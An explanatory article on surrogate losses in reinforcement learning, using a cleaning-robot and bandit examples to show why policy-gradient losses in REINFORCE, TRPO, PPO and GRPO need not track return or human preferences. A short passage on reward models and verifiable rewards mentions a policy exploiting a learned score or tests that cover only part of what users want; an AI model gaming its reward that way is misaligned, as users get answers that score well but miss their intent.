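# Surrogate losses in reinforcement learning: why they may not track reward, and what follows for alignment with preferences

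## What is reinforcement learning meant to maximise, and why does it optimise something else?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial, lists robot control, Go, Dota and Atari games among the method's successes. Developers also use it to train language models to write answers that people like and to solve problems in mathematics and programming.

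Reinforcement learning aims to collect as much reward as possible on average. Its algorithms pursue this aim indirectly, by optimising a surrogate loss that a computer can calculate from a batch of recorded behaviour. Designers hope that optimising this loss will increase reward, and sometimes it does. Even then, people may not prefer the resulting behaviour.

### A robot and two rooms

An example is a cleaning robot that starts each run in a hall. It can sweep the hall, which earns 1 point and ends the run, or drive to the kitchen, which earns no points. In the kitchen, it can sweep for 4 points or switch off for 0, and either choice ends the run.

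The robot is the agent and the flat is its environment. The room the robot is in is the state, the things it can do there are actions, and the points are rewards. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In current practice the policy is a neural network, and training changes its parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities. One complete run is an episode or trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is the return. For long tasks, designers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, partly because an endless sum of rewards may otherwise have no finite value.

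Suppose the robot flips a fair coin to choose its action in each room. A state's value is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The kitchen's value is 2 points, since half the visits earn 4 and half earn nothing. Driving to the kitchen is therefore worth 2 and sweeping the hall is worth 1, so the hall's value is 1.5. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state, so driving has an advantage of +0.5 and sweeping the hall has an advantage of −0.5.

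Values and advantages depend on both the policy and the flat. If the robot swept the kitchen on only one visit in ten, the kitchen's value would be 0.4 and driving there would be a mistake, with a negative advantage, even though the flat hadn't changed.

The quantity to maximise is the expected return, J, which averages over all possible trajectories τ:

J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) · R(τ)

Here π is the policy, P(τ | π) is the probability of trajectory τ under that policy, and R(τ) is its return. The coin-flipping robot has three possible trajectories: it sweeps the hall half the time for 1 point, drives and sweeps the kitchen a quarter of the time for 4, and drives and switches off a quarter of the time for 0, so J = 0.5 + 1 + 0 = 1.5. More generally, if it drives with probability p and then sweeps the kitchen with probability q, J = 1 − p + 4pq. The best policy always drives and sweeps the kitchen,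 which gives J = 4.

The same vocabulary fits a language model. Lambert sets out the correspondence in *Lecture 3* of a course on training with human feedback, and the table shows it beside the robot example. A token is a word or part of one.

| Term | Cleaning robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The room | The prompt and the tokens written so far |
| Action | Sweep, drive or switch off | The next token |
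| What the environment does | Moves the robot or ends the run | Appends the token to the text |
| Episode | One run | One prompt and its complete answer |
| Reward | Points for each action | Usually one score, at the end of the answer |

For a language model, J is the average score of the answers it writes. There is usually no discounting, because each score applies to the whole answer.

### Why J is not an ordinary loss

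The method used to train an image classifier does not carry over directly to J. A classifier's loss is an average over a fixed collection of labelled pictures, and backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating how each parameter affects a loss, gives the direction in which to change the network.

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same tutorial, points out that an ordinary loss is defined on data whose distribution does not depend on the parameters, whereas a reinforcement learner's data come from its own policy. When the robot's chance of driving rises from 0.5 to 0.8, it sees the kitchen in 80 per cent of runs instead of 50. Changing the policy changes both how the robot acts in a room and which rooms it acts in, but a fixed log of old runs shows only the first effect.

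Backpropagation also cannot pass through the environment. Anyone who knows the rules of the flat can differentiate 1 − p + 4pq, but a learning robot has only a record of runs. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the environment's distribution is usually unknown. Even a known environment may have no useful derivative. For example, a program that marks an answer right or wrong gives a score that jumps straight from 0 to 1.

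The policy's parameters do not appear in the environment's rules, so those rules drop out when one differentiates the logarithm of a trajectory's probability. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) shows that sampled outcomes are then enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient of J (the direction of steepest increase), even where the reward is discontinuous. The learner gets this estimate by differentiating a specially built policy-gradient loss, and never has a formula for J itself to differentiate.

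The coin-flipping robot's returns have a standard deviation of 1.5, so estimating its J to a standard error of 0.05 takes 900 runs. An update changes the policy, so those runs no longer give an estimate of the current policy's J. Standard policy-gradient methods therefore make one update per sample of data, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) note in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, which proposes a way to make several. With a language model, every episode is a complete answer, so discarding the data after one update wastes a lot of computation.

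### Reusing old episodes

Reinforcement learning can reuse old data by weighting it with the importance ratio, which is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the general form of the statistical identity behind this ratio. An average over one distribution can be estimated using samples from another by weighting each sample by its probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second.

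Suppose the new robot drives with probability 0.8 and sweeps the kitchen with probability 0.9, while the log still comes from the coin-flipper. The ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for sweeping the hall, 1.6 for driving and 1.8 for sweeping the kitchen. For a run that drives and then sweeps, the two ratios multiply to 2.88. Reweighting the old log gives (0.5 × 0.4 × 1) + (0.25 × 2.88 × 4) = 3.08, which matches J for the new policy, so the old log is enough to evaluate the new policy without running it.

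This reweighting has two limitations. First, the old policy must have given some chance to everything the new one does, since no weighting can recover a run that never took place. Second, the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small changes compound. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes one per cent more likely, the ratio for the answer is about 21,000, and that answer dominates the batch. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), two algorithms widely used for language models, therefore apply the ratio one token at a time. This is far more stable, but the identity then holds only approximately.

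Training is called on-policy when the data comes from the current policy, and off-policy when it comes from a different one. Language-model training is often off-policy even when its designers did not intend it. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which one piece of software generates the answers and another computes the gradients. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. Practitioners also take several updates from each batch to save time, so the later updates use data from an older policy.

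### What a surrogate can share with its target

A surrogate loss is a computable quantity that an algorithm optimises in place of the one it is meant to optimise. (Losses are minimised and returns are maximised, so a surrogate for J needs a minus sign to become a loss.) The idea is much older than its use in reinforcement learning, and the familiar case is classification. The aim there is a low error rate, but *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) explains that a target loss of this sort is typically too hard to compute with or lacks a usable derivative. A small change to a classifier's parameters usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, and when the number does change, it jumps. Practitioners therefore minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, which varies smoothly with the parameters.

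A surrogate may have the same value as its target, the same gradient at a particular point, or the same optimum. Having one of these properties doesn't guarantee either of the others.

Cross-entropy is a consistent surrogate for the error rate. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) defines a surrogate loss as consistent if any sequence of classifiers that drives the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the target risk to its minimum. Away from the minimum, a classifier can have lower cross-entropy than another and still make more mistakes. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels for each of two pictures, and gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 both times. It makes no mistakes, and its average cross-entropy is 0.67. A second classifier gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.49 and 0.99. Its average cross-entropy is 0.36, but it gets one of the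 two pictures wrong.

*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) shows that if a classifier's cross-entropy is within ε of the best that its class of models can reach, its error rate is within √(2ε) of the best, provided the class contains the ideal predictor. Guaranteeing an error rate within one percentage point of the best therefore requires a cross-entropy within 0.00005 of the minimum. This is a worst-case bound, but it holds at any distance from the minimum. Reinforcement learning seldom has a comparable guarantee.

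Surrogate losses in reinforcement learning are mostly designed to match the target's gradient. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) define a surrogate loss as a function whose derivative is an unbiased estimate of that gradient. Their definition doesn't constrain the function's value or where its minimum lies.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses a surrogate that matches J in both value and gradient only at the policy that collected the data, and becomes less accurate as the new policy moves away from it. The surrogate adds the advantages of the new policy's actions to the old policy's J, but weights each state by how often the old policy visited it. If the coin-flipping policy collected the data, the surrogate for the robot that drives with probability 0.8 and sweeps the kitchen with probability 0.9 is 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 2.6, while the true J is 3.08. The surrogate is too low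 because the new robot is in the kitchen in 80 per cent of runs, but the surrogate uses the old policy's 50 per cent.

The optimum of this surrogate need not be the optimum of J. The robot in the earlier example drives half the time but sweeps the kitchen on only one visit in ten, which gives a J of 0.7. Driving has a negative advantage under that policy, so the surrogate is highest for a policy that always sweeps the hall and would always sweep the kitchen if it got there. That policy raises J to 1, but the maximum is 4.

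*Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) gives the general result that, when the old policy visits every state, the policies that maximise the surrogate are the ones that one step of policy iteration would produce. Policy iteration is the classical method of choosing the best action in each state according to the current policy's values, then recomputing the values. A second step would send the robot to the kitchen if it had the new values, but it can't learn them because a robot that always sweeps the hall collects no runs from the kitchen.

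### From preferences to behaviour

We took the robot's points as given, but with language models somebody has to produce the reward. There are two main ways to do this.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a network, called the reward model, to score answers in line with those judgements. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm usually also applies a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving its output distribution away from that of a frozen reference copy.

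In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing a calculated result with the known solution or by running tests on code. The outcome of the check is the reward, and the learning algorithms are the same as with human feedback.

Where the reward comes from people, the whole chain runs:

stated preferences → reward model → expected return J → surrogate loss → trained behaviour

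Stated preferences are the judgements people give when asked to compare outputs. Information can be lost at each arrow in the chain, but two gaps matter most. The first is between loss and reward, where the surrogate improves but J does not. The second is between reward and preferences, where J improves but people like the results no better, or like them less. The reward model is also trained with a surrogate loss, so the same kind of gap occurs at both ends of the chain.

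Checking answers automatically removes the need for a learned reward model but does not change the gap between loss and reward. Its effect on the gap between reward and what the user wanted depends on the task. Lambert's lecture treats a verifiable reward as ground truth that gives the policy less to exploit than a learned score does. That is reasonable for a sum with one right answer, but less so for code, where the tests may cover only part of what the user wanted.

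Detecting the two gaps takes different evidence. Running the trained policy and averaging its returns shows whether the loss fails to track the reward, but not whether the reward matches what the owner wants. If the robot's owner has guests coming and would much rather have the hall swept, the policy with a J of 4 is the wrong one, and someone would have to ask the owner to find that out, because no measurement of loss or return would reveal it.

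## What does the policy loss printed during training tell you?

In policy-gradient training, the printed loss need not fall as the policy improves, whereas an image classifier's loss usually does. The printed loss has the right gradient at the current policy, but its value is not an estimate of the expected return J. It can rise while the return rises, fall without limit while the return collapses, or stay at zero throughout a successful run.

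### How code turns the return into a loss

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, starts from the definition of J as a sum over trajectories. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and ∇ for the gradient with respect to them, then

∇J = Σ ∇P(τ | θ) · R(τ)

because the return of a given trajectory doesn't depend on θ. A learner has only a sample of runs, which can estimate an average, in which each term carries its own probability as a factor. The next step is therefore to rewrite the sum as an average. The log-derivative trick does this. The derivative of log x is 1/x, so ∇P equals P · ∇log P, and therefore

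∇J = Σ P(τ | θ) · R(τ) · ∇log P(τ | θ)

A trajectory's probability is a product of the environment's probabilities (for the starting state and each move to a new state) and the policy's probabilities for each action. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms vanish on differentiation because they don't contain θ. What remains is

∇J = average over runs of [ R(τ) · Σ ∇log π(a | s) ]

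where the inner sum covers every action a that the policy took in a state s during the run. A step in this direction reinforces the actions in a run in proportion to the run's return.

We can check this with the coin-flipping robot. Suppose a single parameter sets its chance p of driving through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that converts any number into a probability. As that parameter rises, the log-probability of driving changes at a rate of 1 − p = 0.5, and the log-probability of sweeping the hall changes at a rate of −p = −0.5. Averaging reward times rate of change over the three trajectories gives 0.5 × 1 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 4 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 × 0.5 = 0.25. Differentiating J = 1 − p + 4pq with respect to the parameter gives the same answer, but REINFORCE doesn't require the formula for J.

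Backpropagation needs a function to differentiate, so programmers write one whose derivative is this expression with the sign reversed:

L = −mean( weight × log π(a | s) )

The weight is the return of the run that contains the action, and the software treats it as a constant. OpenAI's code averages over all the actions in the batch instead of over runs, which rescales a batch's gradient but doesn't change its direction. The loss in code for language models has the same form. In *Lecture 4*, Lambert adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, multiplies the total by the answer's reward minus the batch's mean reward, averages over answers and reverses the sign.

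### One gradient, many values

The mean reward is an example of a baseline, a number that depends only on the state and that programmers subtract from the weight. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, because a policy's action probabilities always sum to 1 and so the gradient of their sum is zero. By the log-derivative trick, this gradient equals the average of ∇log π over the policy's own actions, and multiplying that average by any fixed number still gives zero. The same argument lets programmers drop the rewards that came before an action, which the action could not have affected. Both changes reduce the noise in the estimate. Programmers can also use an action's advantage as its weight without changing the expected gradient.

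The value of the loss does change. The coin-flipping robot's expected loss is 1.73 with returns as weights and 0 with advantages as weights, although J is 1.5 in both cases. The loss is 0 with advantages because every action has the same log-probability, so the positive and negative advantages cancel.

Even with fixed weights, the loss does not track the return. For example, a two-armed bandit is a one-step task in which the learner picks one of two arms and receives that arm's reward. Suppose the first arm gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. A policy that picks the first arm with probability p has an expected return of J = p. The second arm contributes nothing to the loss, so the expected loss on the policy's own data is −p ln p.

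| Chance of the paying arm, p (equal to J) | Expected loss, −p ln p |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.046 |
| 0.10 | 0.230 |
| 0.37 | 0.368 |
| 0.60 | 0.306 |
| 0.90 | 0.095 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 |

As training raises p from 0.01 to 0.37, the return grows 37-fold, but the loss also increases eightfold. After that, the loss falls while the return continues to rise. A printed loss of 0.095 could therefore come from a policy that picks the paying arm 90 per cent of the time or less than 3 per cent of the time.

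Each update still moves the policy toward a higher return. If the policy that collected the data picked the paying arm with probability p₀, the software differentiates −p₀ ln p, treating p₀ as fixed. At p = p₀ this function has a slope of −1, while J has a slope of +1, so a small step that lowers the loss raises the return. The updated policy then collects new data with a different p₀, so the next printed loss is a value of a different function. The plotted loss curve takes one point from each of these functions, so the updates do not follow the slope of the curve itself.

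Subtracting a baseline changes the shape of the loss curve, but the loss still doesn't measure performance. If the programmer subtracts the policy's expected return, p, from each reward, the expected loss rises from 0.045 at p = 0.01 to about 0.22 at p = 0.18, falls to about −0.22 at p = 0.82, then climbs back towards zero as p approaches 1. Any policy that always takes the same action in each state has an expected loss of zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The cleaning robot that always sweeps the kitchen earns 4 and the one that always drives there and switches off earns 0, but both have an expected loss of zero.

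### What happens when training minimises one batch

OpenAI's tutorial *Spinning Up* warns that this loss does not approximate expected return "even in expectation", and that it is useful only for its gradient at the current parameters, on data from those parameters. After the first step of gradient descent on a batch, reducing the loss further is not guaranteed to improve the return. Performance could collapse even as the loss goes to minus infinity, and the tutorial says it usually does. Researchers sometimes say that such a policy has overfitted to the batch, but this differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. A policy with a very low loss on the batch can be bad at the task by any measure.

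A second bandit shows how this can happen. Its better arm gives a reward of −1 and its worse arm gives −2, so a policy that picks the better arm with probability p has a return of p − 2. Suppose p is 0.5 and, by chance, the batch contains only pulls of the better arm. Each pull has a weight of −1, so the loss on this batch is ln p. As p approaches 0, the loss falls without limit, while the return falls toward −2, the return from always picking the worse arm.

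If a sigmoid sets p and the learner takes steps of size 1 on this batch, the first three steps give:

| Steps on the same batch | p | Loss on the batch | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −1.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | −0.97 | −1.62 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −1.40 | −1.75 |
| 3 | 0.13 | −2.02 | −1.87 |

REINFORCE lowers the probability of the better arm here because the arm's reward is negative and the batch doesn't include the other arm's lower reward. The update is still correct on average over all possible batches, since pulls of the worse arm have a weight of −2 and push the policy the other way twice as hard. If the learner collects a new batch after the first step, about 62 per cent of its pulls will be of the worse arm, and the expected update raises p again. A learner that stays on the old batch never gets this correction. Larger batches also help, but less so once the policy is good.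 Ten pulls in a row are all of the better arm in about one in 1,000 batches at p = 0.5, but in about a third of batches at p = 0.9.

Subtracting a baseline prevents this problem. The policy's expected return at p = 0.5 is −1.5, and subtracting it gives the better arm a weight of +0.5 and the worse arm a weight of −0.5. The loss on the one-sided batch becomes −0.5 ln p, which is lowest at p = 1, the best policy. If the baseline is the batch's own mean, as in Lambert's code, every weight in this batch is zero, so the policy stays the same instead of getting worse.

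Even with the baseline, you cannot tell from the loss how good the policy is. Suppose the batch had contained only the worse arm. With the −1.5 baseline, the loss would be 0.5 ln(1 − p), which also falls to minus infinity, but as p approaches 1 and the return rises to its maximum of −1. The loss can therefore fall to minus infinity whether the policy is approaching the worst one or the best one.

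### Why GRPO software often prints a loss near zero

In *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a thread on the forum of the AI company Hugging Face, a user asks whether a model is training at all if the printed loss stays at zero. Another user replies that it is. The printed loss can stay at zero during training because of how the software builds it.

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer an advantage based on how its reward compares with the group's mean. Hugging Face's documentation for its implementation, *GRPO Trainer*, describes the case in which each batch gets a single update. The loss then multiplies each token's advantage by an importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by a copy of that probability that the software treats as a constant. The ratio equals exactly 1, but its gradient is ∇log π, the term that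 REINFORCE uses.

Suppose GRPO samples two answers to a prompt, a right one that earns 1 and a wrong one that earns 0. It subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. When both probability ratios equal 1, these cancel and the loss is 0. The gradient is not zero, so the update still raises the probability of the right answer's tokens and lowers that of the wrong answer's. With ratios of 1, the loss is 0 for any group, whatever share of the answers is right, because the advantages sum to zero.

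Any KL penalty in the loss remains after the cancellation. The forum reply multiplies the run's final KL value, 0.00055, by the penalty's coefficient of 0.04 and gets 0.0000221, close to the reported final loss of 0.0000217. The reply is from a fellow user, not a library developer, but the arithmetic fits the formula well. The size of the gradient, between about 0.06 and 0.12 in the logs, confirms that the parameters were changing, but one has to look at the reward to see whether they were changing for the better.

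The cancellation is exact only if every answer counts equally, but the library now averages over all the tokens in the batch by default, so longer answers count for more. If the right answer has 100 tokens and the wrong one has 300, the loss is −(100 − 300)/400 = +0.5. With the lengths swapped, it is −0.5. Another option in the library divides by a constant, which the documentation recommends setting to the maximum answer length. If that is 1,000 tokens, the first pair of answers gives a loss of −(100 − 300)/(2 × 1,000) = +0.1. The same two answers from the same policy can produce a loss of 0, 0.1 or 0.5, depending on how the software averages. The choice also changes the gradient and therefore what GRPO maximises, which a later section covers.

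The library now sets the KL penalty's coefficient to 0 by default, so with default settings and one update per batch, the printed loss measures only how answer length relates to reward. It is positive when below-average answers tend to be longer and negative when they tend to be shorter. If a model becomes more accurate while its remaining wrong answers grow longer, its loss can go up.

The ratios move away from 1 when the software takes several updates from a batch. Lambert points out that this happens even in a single pass if the software splits the batch into smaller pieces, because the policy has already changed when the software reaches the second piece. If the tokens of the right answer reach a ratio of 1.1 and those of the wrong answer fall to 0.9, the loss with equal weight per answer is −(1.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.1. This number reflects how far the policy has moved towards the better answers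 in the batch. The next section, on PPO's surrogate, discusses whether such a movement raises J.

A loss of zero can also mean that the model is learning nothing. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, and without a KL penalty so is the gradient. Hugging Face's trainer records the average reward separately from the loss, along with the fraction of samples in groups where every answer earned the same reward, so a developer can tell whether a model with zero loss is still learning.

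A textbook chapter from the publisher Manning treats the loss in GRPO mainly as a sanity check and advises developers to follow several measures together: average reward, answer length, accuracy on an evaluation set, the spread of the advantages and the policy's entropy (how varied its choices are). This position is more moderate than OpenAI's, and reasonable. A loss that turns into "not a number" indicates a real fault, such as dividing by zero in a group whose rewards are all equal. But many faults don't visibly affect the loss. For example, one of the silent bugs Lambert lists is using stale log-probabilities as the current ones, which keeps the ratios near 1 and produces a loss that looks normal.

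### When the update may have no objective at all

So far each update has followed the gradient of J, even though the printed loss did not measure J. But when designers discount later rewards, the usual update may not follow the gradient of any function.

With a discount factor γ, the objective is the expected sum of γ^t times the reward at step t. Its exact gradient contains the discount twice. The inner discount shrinks each reward according to how long after the action it arrives. The outer discount multiplies the contribution of an action at step t by γ^t. Most software keeps the inner discount and drops the outer one. With γ = 0.99, the outer discount would give the decision at step 500 a weight of 0.007, so data from late in an episode would hardly affect learning.

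Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that for every γ below 1 there are tasks in which the resulting update is not the gradient of any function. Their counterexample has two states. In the first, one action ends the episode with no reward and the other leads to the second state. There, one action pays 1 and the other pays 0, and either ends the episode. Let x be the probability of moving on to the second state and y the probability of choosing the paying action there, each with its own parameter, and let x′ and y′ be the rates at which x and y change with their parameters. The usual update is then

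- γ · x′ · y for the first parameter
- x · y′ for the second

The discounted objective here is γxy, and its gradient has a factor of γ in both lines. The undiscounted objective is xy, and its gradient has no γ. The usual update has γ in only one line, so it matches neither gradient.

Nota and Thomas use a standard test from calculus to show that no other function fits. If two numbers are the slopes of one smooth surface in two directions, then the rate at which the first slope changes along the second direction must equal the rate at which the second slope changes along the first. Here the two rates are γx′y′ and x′y′, which differ at every setting of the parameters unless γ is 1. Training therefore isn't climbing any surface, so there is no height for the software to print.

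An update can still improve a policy without being a gradient. In the two-state task, both components are positive for any γ above 0, so the update makes both right choices more likely. Nota and Thomas give another example, in which the update makes the policy worse. The policy has one parameter and must choose action A with the same probability p in every state. In the first state, A gives a reward of 1 and the alternative gives −1. In the second, A gives −2 and the alternative gives 2, but A also leads to a later reward of 100 and the alternative to −100. Always choosing A gives a total reward of 99, and never choosing it gives −99.

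With γ = 0, the learner uses only the immediate reward of each action. The first state contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p), so the total is negative and p falls towards 0. The policy ends up with the worst possible total return, −99, and the worst possible discounted return, −1, since a discount of 0 counts only the first reward. This happens even with exact expected updates, so noisy data is not the cause. The outer discount would have prevented it by giving the second state a weight of 0, leaving only the first state's contribution, which favours A.

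Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for discounts of 0.99 and higher if the task is long enough, so the failure doesn't require a discount as extreme as 0. Requiring the policy to act identically in every state is also less artificial than it may look, they argue, because a policy shares parameters between states whenever it is a neural network or can't fully observe its situation. They also distinguish this failure from the ordinary effect of discounting, in which an agent takes 1 point now over 2 points later. That agent still does well on the discounted objective, whereas the policy in their example does badly on both the discounted and undiscounted objectives.

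They also reviewed eight popular algorithms, including PPO, and found that all eight omit the outer discount, though only one of the papers acknowledges it. The theorem doesn't cover all eight, because it assumes an update that uses data from the current policy and exact values, while several of these algorithms reuse old data or add other terms. PPO's surrogate can also still have an ordinary gradient on a fixed batch, because the theorem only rules out a single function whose gradient gives every update as the policy and its data change. Methods without the outer discount have worked well in practice, and Nota and Thomas consider the reasons an open question.

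*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return, which is often what designers care about. In the two-state task with γ = 0.99, the first component is only 1 per cent too low and the second is exact. The bias can be much larger when actions have distant consequences, since a reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1 per cent of its weight. The result therefore matters most for long tasks in robotics and games, where designers commonly use a discount. When γ is 1, as is usual for language models, dropping the outer discount changes nothing because it is 1 at every step, and with exact values the update is the true gradient of J.

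## When does improving the policy surrogate improve the return?

Raising the surrogate raises the return as long as the new policy visits roughly the same states as the old one. This holds for a small enough update because the surrogate and the return have the same value and gradient at the old policy. For larger updates, a proven bound limits how far the return can fall short of the surrogate, but at common discount factors it guarantees improvement only for tiny changes in the policy. The algorithms in use take much bigger steps, so the evidence that those steps work comes from experiments.

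### The exact change in return

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the difference in return between two policies. Researchers now call it the performance difference lemma:

J(π′) = J(π) + average over runs of π′ of [ Σ γ^t · A(s_t, a_t) ]

Here π is the old policy, π′ is the new one, γ is the discount factor and A is the advantage under the old policy. The states and actions come from runs of the new policy.

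The proof adds up the discounted advantages along a run. An action's advantage is its average reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. In the sum, the value of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the value of the first state remains. Averaged over runs, the sum is therefore the return minus the starting value, which equals J(π′) − J(π).

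Take the cleaning robot again, which earns 1 for sweeping the hall and 4 for sweeping the kitchen, with no discount. Suppose the old policy drives with probability 0.1 and, once in the kitchen, sweeps with probability 0.9. The kitchen is then worth 3.6 and J is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 1.26. The advantages are:

| Room | Action | Advantage under the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | Drive | 3.6 − 1.26 = +2.34 |
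| Hall | Sweep | 1 − 1.26 = −0.26 |
| Kitchen | Sweep | 4 − 3.6 = +0.4 |
| Kitchen | Switch off | 0 − 3.6 = −3.6 |

Suppose a new policy always drives and always switches off. Every run has an advantage of 2.34 in the hall and −3.6 in the kitchen, so the lemma correctly gives J = 1.26 + 2.34 − 3.6 = 0.

### Using the old policy's states

A learner can't apply the lemma directly, because it would have to run each candidate policy to find out which states it visits. The surrogate introduced earlier uses the old policy's visits instead:

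L(π′) = J(π) + Σ ρ(s) · Σ π′(a | s) · A(s, a)

where ρ(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the old policy, with later visits discounted. The learner can estimate this sum from old data by multiplying each recorded action's advantage by its importance ratio.

Under the old policy, the robot reaches the kitchen in only one run in ten, so the surrogate weights the loss from switching off there by 0.1. The surrogate's value for the new policy is 1.26 + 2.34 − 0.1 × 3.6 = 3.24, well above the old return, although the new policy's actual return is zero.

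If the new policy drives with probability p′ and sweeps the kitchen with probability q′, the surrogate is 0.64 + 2.6p′ + 0.4q′ and the true return is 1 − p′ + 4p′q′. The difference is

J − L = 4 · (p′ − 0.1) · (q′ − 0.9)

Both factors in the error are zero at the old policy, so the return J and the surrogate L have the same value there. They also have the same gradient there, because the product of two small changes is much smaller than either change. Halving both changes, for example, cuts the error to a quarter. If the robot changes its behaviour in only one room, the surrogate is exact.

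A learner that could set p′ and q′ freely would make the robot always drive, and always sweep rather than switch off in the kitchen, because that maximises the surrogate. But a neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so improving its behaviour in one state may worsen it in another. For example, suppose a single number x sets both the chance of driving and the chance of switching off in the kitchen, and the old policy has x = 0.1.

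| x | Surrogate, 1.04 + 2.2x | True return, 1 + 3x − 4x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.20 | 1.48 | 1.44 |
| 0.375 | 1.87 | 1.56 |
| 0.65 | 2.47 | 1.26 |
| 1.00 | 3.24 | 0 |

The return peaks at x = 0.375 and falls back to its starting level by x = 0.65, but the surrogate keeps rising up to the worst policy in the table. The surrogate and the return have the same slope at x = 0.1, so the learner can use the surrogate to determine which way to move but not how far.

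### How large a step is guaranteed to help

Kakade and Langford proposed a mixture in which, at each step, the agent follows a new policy with probability α and the old one otherwise. The policies in the table mix those in its first and last rows in this way. Mixing in 31 per cent of the last policy gives the best return, while mixing in more than 61 per cent gives a lower return than the first policy alone.

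They also proved that setting α to (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R) raises the return by at least 𝔸²/(8R). Here 𝔸 is the new policy's average advantage in the states that the old policy visits, and in the units they use, both rewards and values lie between 0 and R. With a discount γ of 0.99, R = 1 and 𝔸 = 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the agent follows the new policy for one action in 4,000 and the return rises by at least 0.00125.

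Few practitioners want to store and run mixtures of neural networks. *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, the paper behind the algorithm TRPO, extends the result to any pair of policies:

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C · α², with C = 4γ · A_max / (1 − γ)²

A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, and α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. With two actions, this distance is the absolute change in either action's probability.

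The proof runs both policies side by side so that, at each step, they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first time they differ, but not for the effect of any later differences. The error bound contains α² because the probability that the policies differ twice is on the order of α². Similarly, in the cleaning robot example, the surrogate is wrong only if the robot changes its behaviour in both rooms.

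The right-hand side of the bound equals J at the old policy and never exceeds J elsewhere. An update that raises the right-hand side must therefore raise J by at least as much. If each update is carried out exactly, the return never falls from one policy to the next.

With a discount of 0.99, C is 4 × 0.99 / 0.0001 = 39,600 times A_max. Discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, and moving probability α from the worst action to the best gains at most 2α · A_max per visit. The surrogate can therefore rise by at most 200α · A_max, while the penalty is 39,600α² · A_max. The penalty is larger whenever α exceeds about 0.005, so that is the largest step the bound can support. The guaranteed gain is largest at α = 0.0025, a quarter of a percentage point. At that rate, raising an action's probability from 10 to 90 per cent would take more than 300 updates, even with exact advantages in every state.

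*Trust Region Policy Optimization* calls such steps "prohibitively small", and TRPO departs from the theorem in several ways. The paper first replaces α² with the KL divergence between the policies, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The KL divergence is never smaller than α². The algorithm then drops the penalty and maximises the surrogate under a hard limit on the divergence. This limit applies to the average divergence over the states in the data, because the maximum over all states is impractical to compute. TRPO also uses estimates of the advantages.

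The experiments used a limit of 0.01. At a discount of 0.99, the KL version of the bound gives a penalty of at least 396 · A_max for an update that reaches this limit, while the surrogate can rise by at most about 14 · A_max. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a tighter inequality between the two distances, which would halve the penalty but still leave it far larger than the possible rise in the surrogate. Averaging also weakens the limit, because states that the old policy seldom visits hardly affect the average. If the robot almost never went into the kitchen, it could change its behaviour there completely and barely raise the average.

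*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved bounds that use the average divergence, which partly justify TRPO's limit on that average. The old policy always satisfies the limit, so a policy that exactly maximises the surrogate within it never has a lower surrogate value than the old policy. Under these bounds, such an update can still lower the return, but by no more than an amount that depends on the limit.

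TRPO nevertheless learned to make simulated robots swim, hop and walk in its original experiments, with results averaged over five runs per task. An otherwise similar method that used a fixed penalty instead of a limit could not make the hopper or walker move forward. A stricter version of TRPO that limited the maximum divergence learned somewhat more slowly on cart-pole balancing, the only task small enough to test it on. These results support limiting the size of policy changes, but they don't show that the bound explains why doing so works.

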